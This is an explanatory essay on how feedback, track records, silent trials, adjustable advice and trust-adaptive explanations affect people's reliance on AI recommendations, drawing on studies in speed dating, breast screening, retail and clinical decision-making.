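*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 1,511 people predicted whether couples who had met through speed dating would go on a second date. Participants read about 12 couples, two of them for practice, and gave a probability for each. They then went through the couples again, saw an AI system's predictions and could revise their own. The AI classified about 79% of couples correctly in tests and was, on average, more accurate than the participants.

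After each revised prediction, about half of the participants learned what the couple had actually done. Ahn and colleagues also varied whether the AI explained its predictions. Some people saw a chart of what mattered most to its predictions in general, some saw what mattered to its prediction for that couple, and some saw no explanation.

Like Leffrang and colleagues' river experiment, these experiments measured how far people moved from their first prediction towards the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Researchers call this the weight of advice, and it can be below 0 or above 1. Suppose someone first predicts 40% and then sees that the AI predicts 80%. If she changes her prediction to 90%, she has moved past the AI's prediction and her weight is 1.25. If she drops to 30%, she has moved away from it and her weight is −0.25. Ahn and colleagues call this measure behavioural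 trust, but in Lee and See's terms it is reliance.

Feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations raised it by 0.09 to 0.15, and that effect was not robust. Feedback removed the problem in premise 2 because participants learned the outcome no matter how little of the advice they had used. As a result, they relied more on an AI whose advice was good enough to justify it.

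Feedback improved people's predictions less than it increased their reliance on the AI. Predictions improved by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and by an amount indistinguishable from zero in the second. Ahn and colleagues attribute this to extreme reactions. With feedback, people overshot the AI's advice in 21% of cases instead of 8%, and contradicted it in 7% instead of 3%. The contradictions clearly did harm, but the evidence that overshooting did is weaker. On Ahn and colleagues' fitted curve, predictions kept improving until people had moved about twice as far as the AI advised. Their main measure of error may partly explain this, because exaggeration can lower it. For a couple with a 70% chance of a second date, predicting 70% gives an average error of 0.42, while predicting 100% gives 0.30.

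When people moved towards the AI and did worse as a result, they relied on it less for the next couple, and their next prediction tended to be worse too. This happened only in the group that received feedback. The pattern resembles the start of a spiral, but an error rather than a rejection caused the drop in reliance, and people saw the next outcome whether or not they had used the advice.

Ahn and colleagues also found that people who relied heavily on the AI for one couple tended to do so for the next. They conclude from this that feedback increased trust over time, but the finding shows that reliance persisted, not that it grew. The difference between the groups is better evidence that feedback helps, though ten scored predictions are too few to show whether the benefit lasts.

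### Comparing track records

People can also learn how useful a system is without seeing how their own cases turned out, if they know how often it is right and how often they are. *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) tested this in three experiments, mostly using images of moving dots. Students judged whether the dots were drifting left or right, with help from an algorithm they knew was right 70% of the time. Without help, the students were right about 95% of the time on easy images and did little better than chance on hard ones. They should therefore have ignored the algorithm on easy images and followed it on every hard one.

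In the first experiment, where advice appeared automatically, students largely overruled it when it was wrong about an easy image. In the second, 162 students had to request each recommendation and wait a second for it. They asked for advice on 8% of the easy images and 30% to 40% of the hard ones. The 40% figure came from students who had practised on hard images and seen how badly they performed. On hard images, students were right 67% of the time when they asked for advice and 59% when they didn't.

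In the third experiment, 65 students saw the algorithm's score beside their own after every block of images. They asked for its help on hard images more often as the experiment went on, and on about half of those images on average. Telling some students that they would do better by using the algorithm for hard images did not significantly change how often they asked. Liang and colleagues suggest that some students in the second experiment may have wanted to improve by practising, in which case they could have believed the record and still worked alone.

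A comparison of records can therefore weaken premise 1 as well as premise 2. In Gao and Lee's model, reliance depends on trust minus self-confidence. A student who learns that she is right only 52% of the time has reason to lower her self-confidence, even if her trust in the AI stays the same.

Showing people only their own scores is less promising. In the second experiment, it had no overall effect on how often students asked for advice. Among students who had not practised on hard images, those who saw their scores asked less often than those who didn't (15% against 24%), perhaps because they used the scores to track their progress. Liang and colleagues also describe a 1986 experiment in which people had a simple rule for identifying honours students that was right 70% of the time. Some were explicitly warned that most people did worse without the rule. Most participants still departed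 from it and scored lower than they would have by following it. Feedback made departures more common.

Liang and colleagues think some students were checking the algorithm when they requested advice on easy images, which would explain requests that otherwise look wasteful. This is a clever way to learn about a system without feedback. If a student is right with probability p, the algorithm is right with probability q and their mistakes are independent, they will agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

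| Algorithm's accuracy | Agreement on easy images (student right 95% of the time) | Agreement on hard images (student right 52% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68% | 51% |
| 90% | 86% | 52% |

A student who compares the algorithm's answers with her own on easy images, and finds that they agree 68% of the time, can tell that it isn't 90% accurate. She would learn almost nothing from the same comparison on hard images. But checking easy cases works only if the algorithm's performance on them predicts its performance on hard ones. Liang and colleagues set the accuracy at 70% for both, whereas a medical system might find every obvious tumour and miss the subtle ones.

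### Running the system silently

A system's record elsewhere may not apply to a particular hospital, whose patients and equipment may differ. The hospital can produce its own record with a silent trial, also called a shadow trial (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in context*). The system makes recommendations for real patients as they arrive, but the staff treating them don't see its output. The hospital stores each recommendation and, once the outcome is known, compares the system's record with its staff's.

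A system built by Google ran in this way at 12 breast screening sites in London. The connection was read-only so that the AI could not affect anyone's care, according to the trial's ISRCTN registration, *Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Study (AIMS) Part C*. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, by Xi and Golden (2026), who both work at Google, reports that the system processed 9,266 cases over about two months at each of two screening services. Half of its readings were ready within 17.7 minutes of the screening, while the first human reading took more than two days.

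The trial also revealed a distribution shift, meaning that current cases differed from the older ones the developers had used. A threshold that suited the old cases might recall too many women or too few, so the researchers monitored the recall rate and adjusted the threshold during the trial. These local checks were necessary even though the system had already read mammograms from 115,973 women at five services in a test on old data, as *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports.

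Finding such problems while the system runs silently could prevent a loop. If the threshold had been wrong when readers first used the system, they might have seen many false alarms in their first weeks. Because of the hot stove effect, some might then have ignored the system long after the hospital corrected it.

Silent trials give the clearest answer when the outcome can be observed whatever the staff do. At Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes how the researchers hid the predictions from clinicians and compared every one with the actual length of stay.

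The comparison is harder for a sepsis alert. If the system flags a patient without notifying staff and the patient recovers, the flag may have been false, or a doctor may have independently given antibiotics. Even perfectly accurate predictions wouldn't show that acting on them would have helped anyone.

A silent trial also can't raise trust until somebody shows staff the results. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that these trials have received less attention than laboratory development or formal clinical evaluation, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that no formal guidelines exist for them.

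### Cancers that appeared up to three years later

Running an AI silently for two months can't show which women will develop breast cancer. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) avoided waiting for outcomes by using old mammograms from 45,602 women whose later health they could look up. In British screening, two people normally read each mammogram. Warren and colleagues replaced the second reader with Google's system and asked pairs of experienced readers to settle the cases that needed a further decision, as they would at work. Because the mammograms were old, the readers' decisions affected no patients.

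The pairs overruled the AI's advice to recall 2,400 women. Of these, 2,307 did not have cancer, and 93 had a cancer that was found within 39 months. The original screening found 13 of these cancers, another 28 became apparent between screenings, and the next round found the other 52.

People who reject advice don't normally see evidence like those 93 cases. But the readers were right in 96% of these overrides. If they had accepted all the advice they rejected, they would have caught the 93 cancers but recalled about 25 healthy women for each woman with cancer. About 18% of women recalled under the ordinary system with two human readers had cancer, so the rejected recalls would have found cancer much less often than usual.

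Even the 93 overrides were not all clear mistakes. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of these women, and in 36 of those 84 the AI had not marked the right place. A recall also might not have led to an earlier diagnosis, because some of the tumours may have been too small to confirm at the time.

Warren and colleagues suggest that feedback about the AI's predictions and the actual outcomes may help readers interpret its advice. A hospital could build exercises from old cases, so that readers learn within seconds what would otherwise take three years. Showing them only the 93 cancers would be selective feedback in the opposite direction, and they would conclude that the AI is always right when they overrule it. A representative set would contain about 25 correct overrides for each missed cancer.

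### Following advice on purpose

Sometimes people can't learn whether advice is good unless someone follows it. In ESMT Berlin's summary of his research with de Véricourt, Gurkan wants people to learn with machines "constantly, not just selectively". One way to do this is exploration, which means following some advice that currently looks inferior in order to find out how good it is.

Suppose the manager of an online shop chooses between her own idea for a promotion and an AI system's, and sees results only for the one she runs. Her own promotions make a profit 70% of the time. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the system is good, meaning its promotions make a profit 80% of the time, and a 70% chance that it is poor, meaning they make a profit 55% of the time. Overall, she expects its promotions to make a profit 62.5% of the time, which is less often than her own, so she rejects its advice.

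If she tries the system for 40 promotions anyway, she expects to lose 40 × 7.5%, or three profitable promotions. Afterwards, she should keep using it if at least 29 of the 40 made a profit. A good system would pass this test about 91% of the time and a poor one about 2% of the time. For each later promotion, her expected gain is

0.3 × 0.91 × 0.10 − 0.7 × 0.02 × 0.15 ≈ 0.025

The first term is the benefit of switching to a good system, and the second is the loss from switching to a poor one by mistake. She can expect to break even on the trial after about 120 promotions and to be more than 20 ahead after 1,000. If she had only 50 left to run, the trial wouldn't be worthwhile.

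If she gave the system only a 5% chance of being good, the trial would cost more and succeed less often, and she would need about 1,700 later promotions to recover the cost. The people who trust a system least therefore have the least reason to test it, even when they calculate correctly. This makes it hard for one person to leave a low-trust equilibrium, but a company with 50 such managers could run the trial once and share the results with all of them.

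The manager shouldn't pick the promotions for the trial herself, because she would probably choose the system's most sensible suggestions and make its record look better than it should. She could instead follow one in every ten suggestions, chosen at random, or follow all of them for a month. Random selection reduces the effect of a lucky or unlucky season, while following every suggestion for a month gives her more experience of the system quickly.

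### When a trial would be wrong

A bad promotion loses a shop money, but the wrong treatment can kill a patient. The doctor in De Véricourt and Gurkan's model never takes a biopsy just to test the machine, and most patients would want their own doctor to do the same. A hospital can justify a trial when experts are genuinely unsure whether the advice is better than usual care, the possible harm is small or reversible, and patients consent where their care might change. It can't justify requiring a nurse to follow advice that he has good reason to think will hurt his patient, like the advice to give fluids that Adam Hart refused to follow.

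Some trials would do harm without even producing evidence, such as one that made judges jail every defendant whom a risk score considered dangerous.

A hospital can make exploration less risky by limiting it to borderline cases, in which the doctor could reasonably go either way, but it then learns about the system only in those cases. It can also check advice without fully acting on it. If doctors dismiss 1,000 sepsis alerts, the hospital could order a blood test for 50 of those patients, chosen at random, and treat only those who turn out to need it.

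Breast screening offers a similar opportunity, because staff can examine a woman further before treating her. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes how NHS Grampian in Scotland tested AI alongside its usual screening, with 10,889 women in the final evaluation. Routine screening found 106 cancers, and staff diagnosed another 11 with the AI's support. A purely silent trial would have delayed those 11 diagnoses.

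Randomising who receives advice is also easier to defend than randomising who must follow it, since clinicians can still refuse. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a large randomised trial in which a generative AI tool improved the quality of clinicians' decisions but made no significant difference to patients' short-term outcomes. After such a result, staff might trust the tool considerably less if their hospital told them only about the pat's outcomes than if it told them about the improved decisions.

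### Estimating what nobody saw

When a trial would be unethical or too slow, researchers can use the cases in which people followed the advice to estimate what would have happened if they had followed it in the other cases. *AI as an intervention* recommends this method, called off-policy evaluation, along with silent trials.

Suppose a system recommends a drug for 100 patients with mild illness and 100 with severe illness. Doctors give it to 20 of the mild patients, of whom 18 recover within a week, and to 80 of the severe patients, of whom 40 do. Of those who received the drug, 58% recovered. But doctors mostly followed the advice for the sicker patients, which makes it look worse than it was. Each mild patient who received the drug can stand for five, and each severe patient for 1.25. The estimate is then that 90 mild patients and 50 severe ones would have recovered if everyone had received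 it, or 70%. (To find out whether the drug helped, the hospital would need the same estimate for patients who went without it.)

This calculation assumes that, among patients with equally severe illness, those who received the drug were like those who didn't. If doctors withheld it from frail patients and the records don't mention frailty, the estimate will be too high. The calculation also works only if doctors followed the advice at least occasionally. If they had rejected it for every patient with mild illness, there would be no results to scale up, so the method is weakest where acceptance is lowest.

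For much everyday advice, no one can even estimate how following it would have turned out. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know, which makes errors hard to spot. Financial or dietary advice can take a long time to show results, a job application can fail for many reasons besides the chatbot's help, and a disagreement about history or a friendship may never have a clear answer.

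### When the evidence counts against the system

Feedback increased reliance in Ahn and colleagues' experiments because the AI was better than the participants. Jones and colleagues gave students feedback on chatbots of different quality. Over the first four conversations, the share of students who deferred to the chatbot when it disagreed with them rose from 80% to 95% if it was always right, and fell from 77% to 54% if it was right half the time. Feedback worked equally well in both cases because it moved students towards the reliance that the chatbot's accuracy justified. A hospital that judged feedback only by whether acceptance rose would wrongly count the second case as a failure.

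Feedback can also show people that a system is wrong without showing them why. The researchers had told the always-wrong chatbot to mislead students, but students who saw its errors rated honest mistakes about as likely an explanation as deliberate deception (5.7 against 5.9 on a scale from 1 to 7). Doctors who learn that most alerts are false may likewise be unable to tell whether the system is useless or its threshold is set wrong. More feedback would only confirm their low opinion, so the hospital would have to change the alerts to win their trust.

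## Changing what the system recommends, when and how

A hospital can change its alerts without building a more accurate system. It might let doctors adjust the recommendations, explain the reasoning to doctors who have lost faith in them, or send fewer alerts. Any of these changes could raise acceptance, but doctors might then also accept more bad advice.

### Letting people adjust the advice

People use an imperfect algorithm more if they can change its forecasts, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. In their first study, 288 people predicted how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model made the same predictions, and participants learned that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most had to choose at the start whether to use the model for all 20 students or rely on their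 own predictions. The researchers varied how much participants who chose the model could change its forecasts. They also ran a second study online with 816 people.

| What people could change | Chose the model (first study) | Chose the model (second study) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Half of the forecasts, by any amount | 73% | Not tested |
| Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
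| Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | Not tested | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | Not tested | 68% |

People found a tiny amount of control almost as attractive as a larger amount. Small adjustments also can't add much error, since changing every forecast by two percentiles in the wrong direction would raise the average error from 17.5 to 19.5 at most. In both studies, people who could adjust the model made smaller errors on average than people who couldn't, because more of them used it.

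The third study matters most for the loop, because it tested whether people would stay with the model after seeing its errors. The researchers assigned 818 people a method for ten forecasts, showed them how accurate they had been, and let them choose a method for ten more. People who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied, more likely to think it forecast better than they did, and more likely to choose it again. In the 2015 experiments, by contrast, seeing the model's errors had put most people off using it.

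In a later pricing experiment by Normann and colleagues, people were also slower to give up the algorithm when they could override it, though this experiment did not limit how far they could depart from its advice.

Small adjustments to a recommendation also preserve evidence about how well it works. If a doctor gives 95 milligrams of a drug instead of the recommended 100, she learns roughly how well the recommended dose would have worked. She wouldn't learn this if she chose a different drug. A hospital that counted only exact matches would record her decision as an override and might conclude that she distrusts the system, even though she followed its recommendation almost exactly.

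But a tight limit stops people from correcting large mistakes. If Adam Hart could have reduced the recommended fluids by only 10%, his patient would still have received most of a dangerous dose. Participants in the first two studies also chose whether to use the model before seeing any of its forecasts, so the results show that control makes people use a model more but don't show that it helps them tell good forecasts from bad ones.

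### When correcting a system lowers trust

Other kinds of involvement can backfire. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had people review a simulated system that drew boxes around objects in images. Some people corrected the boxes, while others only said whether the system had identified the object correctly. Those who corrected the boxes thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less. Believing the system was learning from their corrections made no significant difference. Everyone thought the system was getting worse, although its accuracy stayed the same.

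When the task was to sort texts by topic, and people gave feedback by adjusting a list of the most relevant words, giving feedback did not lower trust. Everyone thought this system was improving, although its accuracy hadn't changed either. Honeycutt and colleagues think the results differed because this feedback was more subjective. A box either fits the object or doesn't, so moving it means fixing a mistake, whereas choosing relevant words is more like teaching the system one's own point of view. Dietvorst and colleagues may also have found the opposite effect because their participants adjusted forecasts before they knew the students' results, so they weren't correcting errors they could see.

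The result with the boxes is some of the best evidence that pushing back against a system can itself lower trust. It doesn't show that lower trust then reduces acceptance, because people were reviewing the system's work rather than deciding whether to take its advice. Still, a hospital that asks doctors to report bad alerts might benefit from asking them to confirm some good ones too.

### Responding to the user's trust

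An AI system could also adapt its behavior to how much the user trusts it. *Adjust for Trust* describes experiments in which doctors diagnosed patients from their symptoms and other people answered school science questions. For each of 30 problems, participants chose an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, and decided whether to switch. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was right 71% of the time, and 64% in a version that overstated its confidence.

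When doctors' trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. (These figures cover cases in which the doctor had first chosen a different diagnosis.)

Across levels of trust, the correlation between trust and switching was between 0.80 and 0.95. This is good support for the claim in premises 1 and 4 that people with less trust reject more advice. Patton and Wickens found a much weaker average correlation, but the results are hard to compare because the higher correlations were calculated after averaging many decisions at each level of trust, which hides most of the variation between individual decisions.

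They then made the AI adapt to the ratings. If a participant's trust was 4 or lower, the AI added three or four sentences supporting its next answer. If it was 9 or 10, the AI gave one or two reasons its answer might be wrong. The table compares these participants with others whose AI did not adapt, when trust was low or high. The ranges cover the doctors and the two versions of the science task.

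| | Support when trust was low | Doubts when trust was high |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected | Fell by 13–31% | Not reported separately |
| Wrong advice accepted | Not reported separately | Fell by 10–23% |
| Both kinds of mistake combined | Fell by 9–38% | Fell by 19–36% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | Rose by 10–19% | Rose by 8–20% |

The timing of explanations mattered. Doctors' decisions became less accurate when the AI always gave a supporting explanation. In one version of the science task, people with low trust also rejected more correct answers than they did without explanations. The researchers suspect that these people had seen too many plausible explanations of wrong answers and had stopped believing any of them.

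Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down, because participants had to wait 15 seconds before they could respond to a supporting explanation. A 10-second pause with no explanation also made people less likely to accept wrong answers when their trust was high.

The method also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, in a test with 30 people in each group. When trust was low, the share of correct answers that people rejected fell from 65% to 44%. When trust was high, the share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 56% to 42%.

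Participants in these experiments learned the correct answer whatever they decided, so even those who rejected the AI's advice could see when it was right. Where people see results only for advice they accept, a well-timed explanation might persuade a sceptical person to accept a good recommendation and thereby also let her see it work. These experiments could not show that second benefit.

A hospital would also have to know how much each doctor trusts the system, and few doctors would rate their trust after every alert. The researchers tried to estimate trust from the AI's record and other features of the interaction, but their best estimates correlated only about 0.5 with people's ratings. The estimates were also poor at detecting when trust was very low or very high.

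An earlier system inferred trust from whether people followed its advice. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020), people searched simulated buildings where gunmen might be hiding. A robot that was right 70% of the time recommended light or heavy armour. It could show only its recommendation, add a sensor reading, or add both a sensor reading and thermal images. People made the best decisions when they always saw everything, but they took the longest. When software chose how much to show based on its estimates of their trust and workload, the quality and speed of their decisions fell between the results for always showing everything and always showing only the recommendation.

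In Akash and colleagues' model, people with low trust reject advice more than 99% of the time and people with high trust accept it about 98% of the time, so "trust" here means almost the same thing as acceptance. If a nurse rejected an alert because he had spotted a dialysis catheter, software built on such a model would classify him as distrusting the alert and might try to persuade him to accept it.

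Even accurate trust ratings don't show whether the trust is deserved. If a doctor distrusts a system because it is bad at her kind of case, persuasive explanations could do harm. *Adjust for Trust* suggests that future systems compare a user's trust with the AI's reliability, which would require a local record like the one a silent trial produces.

### An opaque model that colleagues had tested

Letting people see how a system works may make them follow it less. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at a large fashion company, where employees decided how many of each product to send to each store. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade.

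For half of the decisions, the employees received recommendations from a simple model, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, they received recommendations from a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of sales, along with promotions and holidays. The employees accepted the machine learning model's recommendations more often, even though they couldn't easily see how it produced them.

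Interviews suggested that when the simple model recommended something surprising, employees made up an explanation for why it was wrong and then overruled it. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting, because people thought they understood the situation better than they did. Where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves and lower sales.

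The employees also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine learning model. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the model's opacity and how much from the colleagues' involvement. To separate the two effects, the company would also have needed a simple model that colleagues had tested and an opaque one that they hadn't.

The two would have different side effects. If people accept advice because they can't see anything to argue with, they will accept bad advice just as readily. Colleagues who have tested a model can warn others where it fails and spare them the effort of trying it themselves, much as one manager's trial of a promotion system can inform 50 others.

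### Advice for people who follow only part of it

Recommending the best decision, as designers usually do, can be a mistake if people follow only some of the advice. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) shows how to choose recommendations for a person who follows each one with a certain probability and otherwise does what she has always done.

Consider a system that can recommend either the usual drug or a new one. With the usual drug, 80% of patients recover. With the new drug, 90% recover if the doctor halves the dose on the third day, but only 40% if she doesn't. The best decision is the new drug with the lower dose on day three. But the doctor's habit is to prescribe the usual drug and leave doses alone, and she follows each recommendation with probability θ. If the system recommends the best decision, the share of her patients who recover is

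(1 − θ) × 80% + θ × [θ × 90% + (1 − θ) × 40%]

| Recommendations she follows (θ) | All patients who recover | Patients on the new drug who recover |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 84.5% | 85% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 70% | 76.5% | 75% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 65% |

If she follows less than 80% of the recommendations, her patients would do better with a system that recommended the usual drug. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give a similar example in which the best plan does worse than existing practice unless people follow more than 95% of the advice. They also prove that, at any level of partial acceptance, recommending the best plan can be worse than existing practice by an arbitrarily large amount.

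The last column of the table suggests another way for a downward spiral to start. A doctor who follows 70% of the advice sees 75% of her patients on the new drug recover, compared with 80% on the usual one. If she blames the recommendation rather than the doses she didn't change, she will follow less of the advice. At 50%, only 65% of her patients on the new drug recover, so the advice looks worse still. Her rejections really do make the advice she accepts turn out worse, and no evidence has to be missing. (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model doesn't include this feedback, because they treat the level of acceptance as fixed.)

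The system could avoid the problem by recommending the usual drug. Better still, it could combine the two steps into one order that lowers the dose automatically. A doctor who accepted 70% of these combined orders would see 87% of all her patients recover.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also describe how the Chinese retailer Alibaba changed its advice to warehouse workers. Its software recommended a box for each order but did not account for items that fold or compress, so workers could sometimes use a smaller box. Researchers changed the recommendations for orders where they expected workers to overrule the software more than half of the time. Workers then rejected 19.3% fewer recommendations, and packing took 4.5% less time. The time saved is a useful check because a system trained only to increase acceptance could have reduced rejections without making packing faster.

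### Holding back some of the advice

Users might trust a system more if it gave advice only when the advice was likely to help. Sending fewer recommendations might also make users more likely to accept the rest. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians were less likely to accept reminders that arrived with many others.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an AI withholds predictions that might mislead people. They asked 259 clinicians in nine American states to treat simulated patients, based on real cases, who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them, and each condition had its own treatment. For some patients, the AI gave a wrong prediction about at least one condition. Half of the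 clinicians saw these predictions, while the other half saw a message saying that the model deferred to them.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped them from causing unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without any AI. Perhaps they took the lack of a prediction about a condition to mean that the patient didn't have it, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. Clinicians who had never used such a tool missed treatments 13 percentage points more often when the AI withheld a prediction than when there was no AI. For those who had used one, the increase was only two points. People may learn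 to interpret a withheld prediction correctly, but the clinicians who had used such a tool also tended to be older and were more often physicians.

The researchers in this experiment already knew the diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones to make the test more realistic. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong. If it were right about 80 of 100 patients and withheld its 20 least certain predictions, 15 of which were wrong, users would see five errors among 80 predictions instead of 20 among 100. That should help preserve their trust, but Jabbour and colleagues measured treatment decisions, not trust.

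An AI's uncertainty is also only part of what matters. Advice that is usually right can be useless to someone who already knows the answer, while mediocre advice can help someone who is guessing. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, therefore propose showing information only where it should reduce people's errors. They define its value in a given kind of case as

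value = people's error rate without the information − their error rate with it

For instance, a clinic might see equal numbers of two kinds of patient. Doctors misdiagnose 40% of the first kind without advice and 25% with it, so the value of the advice is 15 percentage points. They misdiagnose 10% of the second kind without advice and 14% with it, so its value is −4 points. Per 100 patients, they would make 25 mistakes without advice, 19.5 if they always saw it, and 17.5 if they saw it only for the first kind.

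In two user studies, people did at least as well when such a rule determined which cases came with information as when they chose for themselves, though the size of the advantage depended on the task. Giacchetta and colleagues suspect that people follow advice less when it appears automatically than when they have asked for it. However, the students in Liang and colleagues' study often didn't ask for help when they needed it.

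The rule could also build a low-trust equilibrium into the software. It measures how much the advice improves people's decisions, so good advice that doctors ignore has a measured value of zero. The system could then stop showing that advice, leaving doctors no chance to find out that it was good. To avoid this, the hospital could keep showing the advice in a small, random share of cases and separately record how often the advice itself was right.

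### Repairing trust after an error

After a serious mistake, the organisation responsible for a system can apologise, explain what went wrong, or show that it has fixed the fault. Each gives users a very different reason to trust the system again.

Suppose a doctor has seen 100 sepsis alerts and 20 were wrong, 12 of them because of a faulty temperature sensor. If the hospital only apologises, the system's record is still 80 correct alerts out of 100, and she has no reason to expect fewer errors. If the hospital explains the fault and says it has replaced the sensor, she can set those 12 errors aside and judge the system on the other 88 alerts, of which 91% were right. But she will only do this if she believes the explanation. If the hospital shows her the next 100 alerts and what happened to the patients, she can check for herself, and should find about nine errors instead of 20.

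Explanations can still help, because people often can't work out the cause of an error on their own, as Jones and colleagues' experiments showed. Someone who knows a temperature sensor failed can also keep using the system for patients whose temperature she has taken herself.

Reassuring words seem to do little by themselves. In one *Adjust for Trust* experiment, participants with low trust saw a ten-second message saying the AI was thinking, though it was doing no extra reasoning. Like an apology, the message suggested greater care without providing evidence of it, and it did not noticeably reduce participants' mistakes about when to follow the AI's advice.

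There is better evidence that good performance repairs trust. Reliance recovered in Leffrang and colleagues' river experiment as people saw good results after a failure, and trust recovered in the same way in Liu and colleagues' driving experiment. Neither experiment compared this recovery with the effect of an apology or an explanation. They also covered only ten rounds of forecasts and ten intersections, respectively, which is too few to show whether repaired trust lasts.

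People can recover in this way only if they see the improvement, as in Gao and Lee's simulation of a repaired controller. The doctors who most need to see that a hospital has fixed its alerts now close them unread, so the hospital would have to show them the alerts' new track record. That record should cover every recent alert, not just the old cases that the developers set out to fix.

### Raising acceptance of good advice but not bad

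A method that makes people accept more advice, good or bad, can do some good and still lower their trust. Imagine that a doctor and an AI system disagree about 100 patients, and the system is right about 60 of them. If a new feature makes her 20 percentage points more likely to accept the system's advice, whether or not it is right, she accepts 12 more good recommendations and eight more bad ones. Her patients are slightly better off. But in Yang and colleagues' experiment, a failure lowered trust about three times as much as a success raised it. At that ratio, the eight extra failures would lower her trust about twice as much as the 12 extra successes would raise it, and she might end up accepting less advice than before.

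A good method should therefore raise acceptance of good advice without raising acceptance of bad advice. The evidence for the methods above is uneven.

| Method | Effect on good advice | Effect on bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing small adjustments | People use it more | They probably use it more too, but can correct small errors |
| Supporting explanations when trust is low | People accept it more | Any increase in acceptance is smaller than the gain for good advice |
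| Reasons for doubt when trust is high | Any increase in rejection is smaller than the gain for bad advice | People accept it less |
| An opaque model that colleagues have tested | People probably accept it more | Unknown |
| Withholding likely errors | People lose whatever good advice the system withholds | People see less of it, but may misread the silence |

Explanations that depend on the user's trust have the strongest evidence, because *Adjust for Trust* measured both kinds of mistake. They are also the hardest to use in practice, because users outside a laboratory don't report their trust after every decision. Combining two steps into one order is much easier, but it helps only if the combined advice is good.
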